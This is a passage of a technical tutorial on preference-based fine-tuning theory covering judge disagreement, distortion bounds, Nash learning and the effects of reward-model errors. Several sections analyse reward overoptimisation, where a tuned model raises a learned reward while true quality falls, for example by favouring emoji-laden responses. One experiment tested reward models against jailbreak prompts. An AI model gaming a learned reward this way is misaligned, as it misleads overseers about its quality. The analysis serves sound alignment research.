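For text, Kaufmann and colleagues used agreement between annotators in place of response times. They treated a pair on which most annotators agreed as a strong preference, which makes a split a weak one. That is right if everyone finds the two responses about equally good, but annotators may also split because each side strongly prefers a different response.

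## When the judges disagree

The Bradley–Terry fit assumes that a single reward lies behind every judgement, so it treats disagreement as noise. Suppose instead that each judge i has their own reward r_i and chooses by it. If a randomly chosen judge makes each comparison, the probability that y wins is

P(y beats y') = average over judges of σ(κ(r_i(y) − r_i(y')))

The developer sees only these win rates, and the fitted reward model still gives each response a single score. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a judgement but is missing from the reward model's input, such as who the judge was or which instructions they followed.

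In one hypothetical example, a company tunes a college-admissions chatbot on its customers' feedback. Most of the customers come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. The tuned chatbot therefore mentions the grant less, which helps most users slightly but badly hurts the students who needed to know about it.

Suppose 20% of users value an answer that mentions the grant at 1 and one that omits it at 0. The other 80% value the answer that mentions it at 0 and the one that omits it at 0.15. The answer that mentions the grant has the higher average reward, 0.20 against 0.12. But if κ = 4.6, the answer that omits it wins 53% of comparisons and gets the higher fitted reward.

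This section treats the average of the judges' rewards as the true reward. This choice requires everyone's rewards to be on a common scale, here from 0 to 1. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that an average ignores how evenly the benefits are shared. A response worth 2 to everyone has the same average as one worth 3 to half the judges and 1 to the rest.

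### What the fitted reward ranks

The fitted reward ranks responses by their average win rate against the responses in the comparison data, provided there is unlimited data and each response has a separate score. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove this for judges with different rewards. The average win rate is called the Borda count, after an eighteenth-century voting rule.

Halpern and colleagues give a short proof. Let μ be the distribution from which the developer draws responses to compare. The slope of the loss with respect to y's score is proportional to the gap between y's predicted average win rate and its actual one. At the minimum the slope is zero, so

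Σ_z μ(z) · σ(r̂(y) − r̂(z)) = Σ_z μ(z) · P(y beats z)

The right-hand side is the Borda count of y. The left-hand side rises with r̂(y), so a higher Borda count always means a higher fitted reward.

If all judges share one reward, this order is correct. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that it also matches the order by average reward when the judges' departures from the average are independent and follow the same distribution for every response. The two orders can differ when some responses divide the judges more than others.

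For example, suppose 60% of judges value three responses d, e and f at 1, 0.1 and 0, and the other 40% value them at 0, 0.2 and 0.1. Every judge always picks the response they value more, and the developer has the judges compare all pairs equally often.

| response | average reward | wins against d | wins against e | wins against f | average win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| d | 0.60 | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
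| e | 0.14 | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| f | 0.04 | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

Response d has more than four times the average reward of e, and a majority prefers d to each of the other responses. But e gets the highest fitted reward because everyone prefers it to f. The lower the developer sets β, the more probability the tuned model gives to e.

The Borda count loses information about how strongly judges prefer a response. With noiseless judges, a response's count is the share of other responses that each judge would rank below it, averaged over the judges. A judge who values d at 1 adds no more to its count than one who barely prefers it. Siththaranjan and colleagues note that this is sometimes an advantage, since a rule that gave full weight to extreme preferences could let a small group with strong preferences decide.

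The order also depends on which responses the developer compares. In the example, d comes first if f makes up less than a fifth of the responses drawn, even if the judges' preferences stay the same. This is more likely to matter with language models because they can produce many paraphrases of the same answer, and each paraphrase of f adds to its share. Halpern and colleagues describe a remedy by Procaccia and colleagues that gives less weight to responses with many near-duplicates. The developer then has to decide how similar two responses must be to count as near-duplicates.

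Judges who understand the rule have a reason to misreport their preferences. If the 60% claimed to prefer f to e, e's average win rate would drop to 40% and their favourite, d, would come first.

Real reward models share features across responses, which can make their ranking worse than the Borda count's. Halpern and colleagues restate a result by Ge and colleagues that a reward fitted as a weighted sum of fixed features can rank one response above another even when every judge prefers the second.

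Siththaranjan and colleagues also looked for hidden context in real data, using a public Anthropic dataset in which people judged half of the pairs for helpfulness and the other half for harmlessness. They tested reward models on jailbreaks, which are prompts written to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. A reward model fitted only to the harmlessness judgements scored the harmful answer above a safe one for 4% of these prompts. The figure was 52% for a model fitted only to the helpfulness judgements and 25% for one fitted to both.

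Their remedy was a reward model that predicts a distribution of scores for each response, with a wider distribution where judgements conflict. Ranking responses by the 1st percentile of that distribution cut the 25% to 13%, while accuracy on helpfulness fell only from 68% to 66%. Collecting more comparisons would not remove the width, because it measures disagreement.

### How much average reward the tune can lose

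Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure the loss with a ratio they call distortion:

distortion = (best average reward of any model within the KL budget) / (average reward of the tuned model)

A method's distortion is the largest value this ratio can take over all populations of judges, reference models and budgets, given unlimited comparisons. A distortion of 2 means the method always attains at least half of the best possible average reward. The analysis covers one prompt at a time, so it leaves out errors in generalising across prompts.

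Some loss is unavoidable. If each person makes only one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

D(κ) = (κ/2) · (1 + e^(−κ)) / (1 − e^(−κ))

This is 1.08 at κ = 1, 2.34 at κ = 4.6 and 5.0 at κ = 10.

To prove it, Gölz and colleagues construct a population whose comparisons contain no information about which response is best. They set κ = 4.6 and make one of many responses special. A minority of 18.7% values the special response at 1 and all the others at 0. The remaining 81.3% value the special response at 0 and the others at 0.1. The minority's strong preference offsets the majority's weak one, so every pair splits 50–50. The special response has an average reward of 0.187 and each of the others 0.081, but the data would look the same whichever response was special. With enough responses, a method will almost never pick the special one, so it loses a factor of 2.3 in average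 reward. Weakening the majority's preference further, and adjusting the shares to keep the splits even, raises the factor to 2.34.

The formula for D(κ) comes from the shape of the logistic curve. Near a gap of zero, each unit of reward moves the win rate by κ/4, which is 1.15 at κ = 4.6. Over a full gap of 1, the win rate moves by σ(κ) − ½ = 0.49. D(κ) is the first figure divided by the second, and it measures how many more votes weak preferences count for, per unit of reward, than strong ones. Sharper judges make the problem worse because the curve flattens sooner. When κ is small, the curve is nearly straight and D(κ) is close to 1.

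A second comparison from the same person could help. In the construction, members of the minority would pick the special response almost every time they saw it, and that pattern would reveal the minority. Halpern and colleagues report that, under some conditions on how preferences are structured, two comparisons per person are enough to identify the whole mix of judges. But extra comparisons help only if the method uses the link between a person's answers. Gölz and colleagues prove that, for a class of methods that includes the ordinary fitted reward, the bound still holds however many comparisons each person makes. A developer who wants to do better should at least record which judge made each comparison.

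### How a KL budget can multiply the loss

With no limit on divergence, a tune on the fitted reward moves all its probability to the response with the highest Borda count. Gölz and colleagues show that the tune's distortion is then at most D(κ)², which is of order κ², and at least roughly κ when κ is large. *Utilitarian Distortion Under Probabilistic Voting* (Alipour and Goyal, 2026) lowers the upper bound to 2·D(κ) for comparisons that weight all rivals equally. At κ = 4.6, the bound falls from 5.5 to 4.7.

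With a KL budget, the distortion can grow exponentially in κ. Gölz and colleagues show this with three responses, a, b and c, unrelated to those in the running example. The table gives a version of their example with κ = 4.6.

| response | reference probability | reward for 4% of judges | reward for 96% of judges | average reward | wins against c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | almost ½ | 0 | 0.22 | 0.21 | 4.6% |
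| b | almost ½ | 1 | 0 | 0.04 | 4.9% |
| c | almost 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.96 | – |

Suppose the developer draws c for comparison 200 times as often as a or b. The scores of a and b then depend almost entirely on how they do against c, and both nearly always lose. Response b does slightly better than a, because its few supporters choose it over c almost every time. Most judges slightly prefer a to b, but this barely changes how often a beats c, because the logistic curve is nearly flat there.

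In direct comparisons, a beats b 70% of the time, but only about one comparison in 20,000 is between the two. No single set of scores can reproduce all three win rates, so the fit is less accurate on the rarest pair and gives b the higher reward.

Without a KL limit, this mistake would do no harm. Response c has both the highest fitted reward and the highest average reward, so the tune would move to it. But the reference model almost never produces c, so giving it much probability requires too many nats. A limit of log 2, or 0.69 nats, is enough to move freely between a and b. The tune uses it to favour b and ends with an average reward of about 0.04, when the same limit allows 0.21.

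That is a loss by a factor of 5. At κ = 10, if c dominates the comparisons even more heavily, a minority of 2 in 10,000 is enough to put b ahead, and the loss is by a factor of 500. The minority needed shrinks exponentially with κ, and b's average reward shrinks with it, while a's falls only as 1/κ.

The KL constraint causes the exponential loss by confining the tune to the two responses whose relative scores are least reliable. DPO has the same weakness, because in this setting it gives the same result as fitting a reward and tuning on it. If the developer chooses the two responses in a pair together instead of drawing them independently, the loss can be unbounded at any κ.

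The example is extreme, though. The fitted scores of a and b differ by only 0.03, while c's is about 3 higher, so the tune strongly favours c. For b to still end up with 90% of the probability, the reference probability of c must be below about e^(−200). A single text of a few hundred tokens can easily be that improbable, but a whole type of answer rarely is.

The example also requires comparison data very unlike the reference model's own responses. If the developer drew the comparisons from the reference model, nearly all of them would be between a and b, and a would get the higher score. Gölz and colleagues left open how large the distortion can be in this matched case, giving only a lower bound of roughly κ. The question matters in practice because many developers draw their comparisons from the reference model.

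### Nash learning from human feedback

The trouble starts when the fit compresses many win rates into one score per response. Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, keep the win rates instead. They fit a preference model, which reads two responses together and predicts the share of people who would prefer the first. They then look for the model that does best against its strongest rival:

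π_N = argmax_π min_π' P(π beats π')

where P(π beats π') is the probability that a response from π beats one from π'. With a KL budget, both π and π' have to stay within it. This is a two-player game with the same options on each side, and π_N is its Nash equilibrium, a strategy that no rival can beat more than half the time.

In the earlier example with d, e and f, the method chooses d, which beats each of the others 60% of the time. In the example with a, b and c, it favours a, since c is out of reach and a beats b.

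Sometimes no response beats all the others. Munos and colleagues describe three types of people, each with a preference about only one pair of responses. The first type prefers y2 to y1, the second y1 to y3, and the third y3 to y2, so the majorities form a cycle. If the first type makes up 32.3% of people and the others 33.8% each, y1 has a slightly higher Borda count than the others, and a tune on the fitted reward with no KL penalty always gives y1. The Nash solution gives y1 and y2 with probability 0.338 each and y3 with probability 0.323. A small change in the population changes these probabilities only slightly, but it can switch the fitted-reward tune from one response to another.

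To train a language model this way, Munos and colleagues sample one response from the model in training and another from a blend of that model and the reference model. The reward is the preference model's estimate of the probability that the first response beats the second.

Gölz and colleagues prove that Nash learning has a distortion of exactly D(κ), the lowest that any method can guarantee from one comparison per person. Let π° be the model with the highest average reward within the budget, and write r̄(π) for the average reward of a model π. Since π° is one of the possible rivals, π_N must beat it at least half the time. The logistic curve lies below a straight line of slope κ/4 for positive gaps, and below one of slope σ(κ) − ½ for negative gaps. It follows that

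0 ≤ P(π_N beats π°) − ½ ≤ (κ/4) · r̄(π_N) − (σ(κ) − ½) · r̄(π°)

Rearranging gives r̄(π°)/r̄(π_N) ≤ (κ/4)/(σ(κ) − ½), which is D(κ).

The argument holds for any reference model, any budget and any way of choosing the pairs that gives every pair some chance of appearing. With a KL penalty instead of a cap, the same guarantee holds against every model no further from the reference than the tuned one.

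Gölz and colleagues suppose, as an example, that a person picks the worst possible response over the best one 1% of the time. Then κ = log 99, or about 4.6, and the distortion is at most 2.34. Nash learning would therefore attain at least 43% of the best average reward within the budget. Optimising a known average reward would attain 100%, so not knowing it could lose more than half, even with unlimited data.

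The guarantee is weaker with limited data, especially when some responses rarely appear in the comparisons. In the example with a, b and c, the method has to learn that a beats b from one comparison in 20,000. A preference model may be able to infer this from similar pairs, but the proof does not cover that.

A policy can also do well on average but badly for some groups. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, extend the guarantee to every group on a list chosen in advance, even if the groups overlap, by letting the distribution of responses depend on which groups the user belongs to. They tested the method on 3,369 people's ratings of four coffees, simulating one noiseless comparison per person, with a budget of 0.5 nats. For the worst-off group, the distortion averaged 1.28 under Nash learning and 1.08 under their method.

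Serving the four coffees at random, with no tuning, gave 1.12. Nash learning raised the average reward across the population but lowered it for several groups. An AI model, playing the role of different people, also rated six answers to the question of why the sky is blue. The figures for those answers were 1.36 for Nash learning, 1.07 for the group method and 1.74 for random choice.

For noiseless judges D(κ) is infinite, so the theory gave no guarantee in either test. The measured losses were still small, which suggests that ordinary disagreements are much milder than the ones in the proofs. Brodkey and colleagues did not include a tune on a fitted reward in their comparisons, so their results do not show how often its larger worst-case loss occurs in practice.

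## How errors in the learned reward change the tuned model

Most developers have too few comparisons to learn the reward without errors, and disagreement among judges would leave errors even if comparisons were unlimited. Errors from any source affect the tuned model through the same formula as the true reward, so we can calculate how much harm they do.

### The price of not knowing the reward

Suppose a prompt has only two responses, each with reference probability ½. One has a true reward of 1 and the other 0. If the developer knows which is which, the best tuned model at β = 1 gives the better response with probability 0.731, and the objective J is log[(e + 1)/2] = 0.620. A developer who doesn't know which response is better should leave the reference model unchanged, because any shift increases the KL penalty and is as likely to lower the reward as to raise it. J then stays at 0.500,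 which is 0.120 lower than if the developer knew.

A single comparison recovers part of the loss. A judge with κ = 1 picks the better response 73.1% of the time, so after one verdict the winner has an expected reward of 0.731 and the loser 0.269. With these expected rewards, the formula gives an average objective of 0.526.

| what the developer has | objective at β = 1 | objective at β = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
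| no information | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| one comparison | 0.526 | 0.594 |
| ten comparisons | 0.599 | 0.780 |
| the true reward | 0.620 | 0.831 |

Knowledge is worth more at the lower β because the developer can act on it more cheaply. When β is large compared with the differences in reward, expanding β · log E_ref[exp(r*/β)] in powers of 1/β gives the size of the gap:

J(π*) − E_ref[r*] ≈ Var_ref(r*)/(2β)

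The variance here is 0.25, so the approximation gives 0.125 at β = 1, close to the exact 0.120. At β = 0.25 it gives 0.5, well above the exact 0.331. At that β, the best model already gives the better response 98% of the time and has little left to gain.

*Sharp Analysis for KL-Regularized Contextual Bandits and RLHF* (Zhao, Ye and colleagues, 2024) uses nearly the same example, repeated over many prompts, to prove how many comparisons any method needs. The proof relies on a model that gives the better response no more than half the time losing at least as much as the reference model does. The resulting rates depend on where the comparisons come from, which the next section covers.

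### What an error costs

The derivation of π* showed that any model q has J(q) = β · log Z − β · KL(q‖π*). Let π̂ be the model that the formula gives for the learned reward. Its shortfall from the best possible objective is therefore

J(π*) − J(π̂) = β · KL(π̂‖π*)

Researchers call this shortfall regret. *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods* (Kang, 2026) gives the same identity averaged over prompts. The identity is exact for errors of any size.

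The error in the learned reward is δ = r̂ − r*. Dividing the formula for π̂ by the formula for π* shows that π̂ is proportional to π* · exp(δ/β). Tuning on the learned reward therefore has the same result as tuning on the true reward and then tuning again on the error.

Now introduce the error gradually. Let π_t be the model for the reward r* + tδ, with t going from 0 to 1. Its objective, scored with the true reward, is

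J(π_t) = β · log Z_t − t · E_t[δ]

As t increases, β · log Z_t rises at the rate E_t[δ], and t · E_t[δ] rises at the rate E_t[δ] + t · Var_t(δ)/β. The two E_t[δ] terms cancel, so J falls at the rate t · Var_t(δ)/β. Adding up the fall from t = 0 to t = 1 gives

J(π*) − J(π̂) = (1/β) · ∫₀¹ t · Var_t(δ) dt ≈ Var(δ)/(2β)

The approximation holds when the error is small compared with β, because the variance then hardly changes along the way and the integral of t is ½. Zhao and colleagues prove a similar result, with the variance taken at a single intermediate reward. Their lemma omits a factor that appears in its proof. This factor lies between 0 and 1 and tends to ½ for small errors, so the lemma is safer to use as an upper bound.

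An error that adds the same amount to every response's score has no variance and causes no shortfall. If no score is off by more than ε, the variance is at most ε² and the shortfall at most ε²/(2β), so halving ε cuts the bound on the shortfall to a quarter. With ε = 0.1 and β = 1, the shortfall is at most 0.005. Without the KL penalty, it can be as large as 2ε, or 0.2, because overrating one response by ε and underrating another by ε can put the first ahead even when the second is better by almost 2ε.

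Lowering β raises both the gain from a correct reward and the cost of a wrong one, in the same proportion. For a gentle tune, the net change from the reference model is

J(π̂) − J(π_ref) ≈ [Var_ref(r*) − Var_ref(δ)]/(2β)

By this measure, a gentle tune is worth doing only if the errors vary less across responses than the true reward does.

### The running example with a wrong reward

The earlier prompt has three responses, a, b and c, with reference probabilities 0.60, 0.39 and 0.01, and only b is good. Suppose their learned rewards are 0, 1 and 4. These scores are right for a and b but far too high for c, which the reference model rarely produces. Response c might be full of bold type and emoji, which Zhao and colleagues mention as a way for a model to score well on a learned reward.

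| β | mean true reward (probability of b) | probability of c | mean learned reward | KL divergence (nats) | objective | best possible objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| reference model | 0.390 | 0.010 | 0.430 | 0 | 0.390 | – |
| 2 | 0.488 | 0.056 | 0.713 | 0.081 | 0.326 | 0.451 |
| 1.34 | 0.508 | 0.122 | 0.996 | 0.261 | 0.158 | 0.482 |
| 1 | 0.481 | 0.247 | 1.470 | 0.679 | −0.199 | 0.513 |
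| 0.5 | 0.087 | 0.895 | 3.668 | 3.831 | −1.829 | 0.625 |

As β decreases, the mean true reward rises to a peak of about 0.508 near β = 1.34 and then falls. Below β = 0.79 the tuned model is worse than the reference model, although the mean learned reward is still rising. Overoptimisation is the stage at which the learned reward rises while the true reward falls.

Lowering β always raises the mean learned reward, because that is the reward the tune maximises. As 1/β grows, the mean true reward changes at a rate equal to the covariance of the two rewards under the tuned model, which can change sign. Here the covariance starts positive because the reference model mostly produces a or b, which the learned reward ranks correctly. As c becomes more common, high-scoring outputs are increasingly c rather than b. The covariance in this example equals the probability of b times (1 − mean learned reward),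 so the mean true reward peaks when the mean learned reward reaches 1.

Even before the peak, the error means that a given gain in true reward requires a larger KL divergence. Tuning on the learned reward takes 0.261 nats to reach a mean true reward of 0.508, while tuning on the true reward takes 0.031 nats to reach 0.513.

How soon overoptimisation begins depends on how far the bad response leads in learned reward. In an example from *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026), two ordinary responses each have reference probability 0.49, and a rare third has 0.02. Their true qualities are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, but their learned rewards are 0.62, 0.48 and 0.64, so the worst response ranks first by only 0.02. Under the formula, lowering β raises the mean quality from 0.74 to a peak of about 0.86 near β = 0.035, and the mean drops below 0.74 only when β is under about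 0.008. A developer with a moderate β would never notice that the reward model ranks the worst response first.

Gao and colleagues measured this rise and fall with their gold reward model, and the shape of the resulting curves is relevant to choosing how large a KL budget to allow.

### Which yardstick to use

In the running example, tuning at β = 1 raises the mean true reward from 0.390 to 0.481 but lowers the objective from 0.390 to −0.199. For a gentle tune, the mean true reward improves whenever the true and learned rewards have a positive covariance under the reference model, but the objective improves only if the error's variance is smaller than the true reward's. In the example, the error's variance is 0.158 and the true reward's is 0.238, so a very gentle tune improves both. At β = 10, the objective is 0.392.

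The right measure of the damage from reward errors depends on why the developer uses a penalty. If the developer wants to keep the reference model's variety or fluency for its own sake, divergence is bad in itself and the KL-regularised objective is the right measure. If the penalty is only meant to guard against errors in the reward, the developer does not care about divergence itself, and the mean true reward is the better measure. Error bounds for KL-regularised tuning usually apply to the objective, so a small bound does not directly imply a small loss of true reward.

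Kang proposes a third measure, temperature-zero regret, for developers who sample several responses and serve the one with the highest score. It is the reward lost by serving the response with the highest learned reward instead of the truly best one, so it depends only on which response ranks first. If the learned rewards in the running example were 0, 0.5 and 0, the top response would be right and this regret would be zero, but a tune at β = 1 would still fall 0.031 short of the best objective. If the learned rewards were 0, 1 and 4, the regret would be 1, the largest it can be.

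Theories of KL-regularised regret look pessimistic given how well simple tuning methods work. Kang argues that this is because finding the best response takes far fewer comparisons than getting every probability right. His proof assumes that the reward model can represent the true reward, and that under every reward the model could fit, the best response scores higher than any other by at least a fixed margin. The margin is a strong assumption because long free-form answers often have near-equivalents.

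### A learned reward that cannot be overoptimised on average

The wrong reward in the running example had a score of 4 in a world where rewards only go up to 1. A developer who knew the range would have distrusted that score. Bayesian statistics makes this kind of distrust systematic. It starts from a prior, which records how likely each possible reward function is before any data, and updates it on the comparisons D. The posterior mean of a response's reward is its average over the reward functions that remain plausible, weighted by their updated probabilities:

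r̂(x, y) = E[r*(x, y) | D]

Now let the developer choose any model π after seeing D. The choice can depend on the true reward only through D, so once D is fixed, the probabilities π(y|x) are fixed too. The expected true reward is therefore

E[Σ_y π(y|x) · r*(x, y) | D] = Σ_y π(y|x) · r̂(x, y)

If the learned reward is a correct posterior mean, a model's expected true reward equals its mean learned reward. This holds for every model, and so for every β. Lowering β never reduces the mean learned reward, so it never reduces the expected true reward either, and there is no overoptimisation on average.

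The same reasoning applies to the objective because the divergence does not depend on the true reward. Tuning on the posterior mean therefore gives the highest expected objective that any method can get from the data. This is never lower than the reference model's expected objective, because keeping the reference model is always an option.

An individual tune can still go wrong. In the two-response example at β = 0.25, after one comparison, the tuned model gives the winner probability 0.864. The mean true reward is 0.864 in the 73% of cases where the winner is the better response, and 0.136 in the other 27%. The average over all cases is 0.668, which equals the value the learned reward predicts.

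This argument includes no extra adjustment for uncertainty, because only the mean reward matters when the objective averages the true reward. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) shows that another Bayesian approach, which treats exp(r/β) as the probability that a response is optimal, replaces the reward with a score above its mean and so favours uncertain responses. Subtracting a penalty for uncertainty makes sense mainly when the mean itself is unreliable, as a later section explains.

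### Unbiased scores still disappoint

An unbiased estimate, which is not the same as a posterior mean, has errors that average to zero over repeated datasets when the true reward is fixed. But a developer has one dataset and selects the responses that score well in it, which disproportionately have errors in their favour. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) describes this effect in business decisions. *What Causes Post-Decision Disappointment?* (Vilkkumaa and Liesiö, 2022) considers options that are all equally good and whose estimates have independent, normally distributed errors. The option with the highest estimate is overestimated on average by 0.56 standard deviations when there are two options and by 1.74 when there are fifteen. The paper also analyses 5,610 decisions about transport projects, whose cost overruns totalled $2.77 billion, and attributes only about 24% of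 the overruns to systematic bias in the estimates and the rest to selection.

A tune selects responses more softly, but has the same problem. Suppose the true rewards of the reference model's responses are normally distributed with variance V, and the learned reward adds independent normal noise with variance S. The tune then raises the mean learned reward by (V + S)/β and the mean true reward by V/β. The true gain is smaller than the learned gain, but the mean true reward never falls. A smaller true gain is therefore not enough to show overoptimisation, which requires errors that are negatively correlated with the true reward among high-scoring responses, as with response c.

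The objective changes by (V − S)/(2β), which is a loss when the noise variance S exceeds the signal variance V. The posterior mean corrects for this by multiplying each score's distance from the average by V/(V + S), which shrinks the score towards the average. The change in the objective is then V²/(2β(V + S)), which is always a gain. Shrinking all scores by the same factor is the same as raising β, so when every response's score is equally noisy, a developer can get the full benefit of the correction by choosing a larger β.

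A larger β cannot do this when some scores are much less reliable than others. In the running example, the scores of a and b need no correction and the score of c needs a large one. Raising β shrinks all three together, so holding back c also loses much of the gain from b.

### Why fitted rewards are not posterior means

The Bradley–Terry fit is the reward that makes the recorded choices most probable, regardless of how plausible that reward was beforehand. After one comparison in the two-response example, the fitted reward gap is infinite, so the tuned model always gives the winning response. Its expected true reward is 0.731, but the divergence is 0.693 nats, so at β = 1 the expected objective is 0.038, compared with 0.526 for the posterior mean and 0.500 for no tuning.

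Developers usually penalise large scores or stop the fit early, and either measure acts somewhat like a prior. But they choose the strength for convenience or test accuracy, and neither measure represents anyone's beliefs about the rewards. The scale of the fit is also wrong whenever κ is not 1.

Responses that nobody has compared are a bigger problem. *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) analyses a model of tuning in which rewards are independent across responses, so the posterior mean reward of an uncompared response is the overall average. A neural network instead extrapolates from features that responses share, and its estimate for an uncompared response may be very high or very low.

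Computing a real posterior mean would require a good prior over reward functions and an average over all of them. *Embedded Agency* (2019), in its discussion of the optimizer's curse, calls such estimates "very often intractable in cases of interest" and says they can be trusted only if the truth is among the hypotheses considered. If no reward function in the prior captures what judges care about, more comparisons will move the posterior toward the least bad of the wrong ones.

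Abram Demski had argued that Bayesian estimates defeat this form of Goodhart's law, but he withdrew the claim in *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?*. A later *AISC team report*, by participants in the AI Safety Camp research programme, gives a reason that applies directly to preference tuning. Optimisation usually pushes towards options with little data, so the outcome depends heavily on prior beliefs about how reliable the score is there. The theorem about posterior means is correct, but it requires the developer to be right about the responses that the comparisons provide the least information about.

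### Low test error and a large loss

Developers commonly test a reward model on held-out comparisons from the same source as the training data. A good result is weak evidence of accuracy on rare responses, which a tune can make common. *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Fluri et al., 2024) proves that a sufficiently low expected test error guarantees low regret. But it also proves that for any fixed level of test error, there are realistic data distributions under which a learned reward with that error leads to high regret. Similar problems remain when the tune has a penalty such as the KL term.

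This happens in the running example if c is made far rarer, with a reference probability of one in a million, and given a learned reward of 14. The scores of a and b are still exact. On responses drawn from the reference model, the mean squared error is 0.0002, and a test set of 10,000 responses has a 1% chance of including c. But at β = 1 the formula multiplies the weight of c by e¹⁴, or about 1.2 million. The tuned model then gives c 42% of the time, and the mean true reward falls to 0.369.

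An error of β · log(1/p) in the learned reward is enough to give a response with reference probability p a substantial probability under the tuned model. That error adds only p · β² · log²(1/p) to the mean squared error, a contribution that approaches zero as p does.

The guarantee in the other direction follows from the integral for the shortfall. Suppose the true and learned rewards both lie in a range of width R. No model on the path from π* to π̂ can then make a response more than e^(R/β) times as likely as it was under the reference model, so

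J(π*) − J(π̂) ≤ e^(R/β)/(2β) · (mean squared error under the reference model)

With R = 1 and β = 1, the shortfall is at most 1.36 times the test error. At β = 0.1 the multiplier is about 110,000, so the guarantee is useless unless the mean squared error is below roughly 0.00001. Limiting the range of the learned reward or raising β therefore strengthens the guarantee, which weakens exponentially as β falls.

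The bound in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026) has a similar structure. Its term for reward error depends on the reward model's training error and on a coverage coefficient, which measures how well the comparison data represent the tuned model's responses. More comparisons from the old distribution reduce the training error, while comparisons closer to those responses improve coverage.

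One remedy is to refit the reward model during the tune. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) does this without new judgements, by giving more weight to existing comparisons whose responses have become more likely under the current model. Periodic refitting improved on the baseline methods in summarisation and chatbot tasks. Reweighting cannot help with a response like c if no comparison includes it.

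### Why accuracy is not enough

Reward models are usually scored by accuracy, the share of response pairs they put in the right order. Accuracy depends on which pairs are used. For the learned rewards 0, 1 and 4 in the running example, it is 96% on pairs of different responses drawn from the reference model, because nearly all of those pairs compare a with b. It falls to 2% when the pairs are drawn from the model tuned at β = 0.5.

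Accuracy also doesn't measure the sizes of the gaps between rewards. Rewards of 0, 0.01 and 0 put every pair in the right order, but at β = 1 they raise the probability of b only from 0.390 to 0.392. The inaccurate rewards of 0, 1 and 4 raise it to 0.481. A gentle tune improves the mean true reward by about Cov_ref(r*, r̂)/β, and this covariance is the correlation between the two rewards multiplied by their standard deviations. A learned reward with very little spread therefore barely improves the mean true reward, even if the correlation is perfect.

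In principle, the developer could recover the full gain by reducing β to 0.01, but *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) shows that training may still take too long. The paper studies policy-gradient training, the standard way of tuning against a reward model, in which each step makes sampled responses with above-average rewards more likely. If the model's common responses all have nearly the same reward, the steps are tiny. The higher derivatives of the objective are tiny too, so training cannot soon speed up. The paper proves a lower bound on the time needed to raise the mean reward by a given amount. This bound is proportional to V^(−1/3), where V is the variance of the learned reward under the initial model, so a variance 1,000 times smaller makes the minimum time ten times longer. For a simplified model with a separate parameter for each response,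 the paper also proves that training with a perfectly accurate reward can be arbitrarily slower than training with one that ranks almost every pair of responses wrongly but gives a high score to one good response.

They tested this on Pythia-2.8B, a small open language model, using a stronger reward model called ArmoRM as the true reward. They learned five rewards from sets of comparisons that differed in the share of responses drawn from the initial model. They made a sixth by shrinking the gaps between responses in the true reward while keeping their order. They normalised all the rewards to a common scale before training.

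| reward used for training | variance under the initial model | accuracy on the initial model's responses | accuracy on responses from other models |
|---|---|---|---|
| learned, all comparisons from the initial model | 0.630 | 66% | 63% |
| learned, half from the initial model | 0.555 | 64% | 76% |
| learned, none from the initial model | 0.314 | 59% | 76% |
| true reward | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |
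| true reward with squeezed gaps | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |

Training on the squeezed reward raised the true reward much more slowly than training on less accurate learned rewards. For the first couple of passes through the prompts, training on one learned reward did better than training directly on the true reward. After one pass, the rise in true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with the variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the initial model's responses. An average of variance and accuracy had the strongest correlation with this rise, at 0.94. These correlations come from a handful of rewards, including one that the researchers designed to be accurate and slow, so the negative correlation with accuracy may not hold in general.

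The results don't support choosing a learned reward for its variance alone. When Razin and colleagues trained for longer on learned rewards, the true reward levelled off sooner and sometimes fell. More accurate rewards typically reached a given true reward with less divergence. In another experiment with four public reward models, the least accurate on a standard benchmark had the highest variance for every language model tested. That reward model produced the largest rise in learned reward, but not in true reward.

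The best of the four public reward models also differed between language models, because a reward model's accuracy and variance both depend on which responses the language model tends to give. A developer therefore cannot choose a reward model from a ranking on a fixed set of responses, and has to measure accuracy and variance on responses from the language model that will be tuned.

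## Choosing the reference model and the comparisons drawn from it

A reward model is most reliable on the kinds of responses that judges have compared, and those usually come from the reference model. The choice of reference model therefore affects both the learned reward and what the tune can do with it.

### What the reference model does

A tune can only reweight responses that the reference model already gives, and β limits by how much. When rewards lie between 0 and 1, the limit is a factor of e^(1/β), or 7.4 at β = 0.5. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) build their analysis on this limit in *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF*. At β = 0.5, a tune could raise a response from 1% to at most 7.4%, but a response that starts at one in a million would still almost never appear.

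The reference model usually also generates the responses that judges compare. The formula doesn't require this, and a developer can take pairs from other models or an older dataset. But most of the theory assumes that the responses come from the reference model, because the accuracy of the learned reward is then tied to a known distribution.

The formula also has the form of Bayes' rule, with the reference model as the prior, exp(r/β) as the evidence and π* as the posterior. In the running example at β = 1, the prior odds of b against a are 0.65, the reward multiplies them by e, and the posterior odds are 1.77. This prior is over responses, unlike the prior over reward functions in the previous section. *Sharp Sample Complexity of KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that the objective arises from probabilistic inference, a reading that Korbak and colleagues gave for RLHF in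 2022. Since a model's regret is β times its divergence from π*, coming within ε of the best objective is the same as learning the posterior to within ε/β nats.

These roles can conflict. A good prior gives bad responses such as c very little probability, but a good source of comparisons produces them often enough for judges to reject them.

### Why rare responses get unreliable scores

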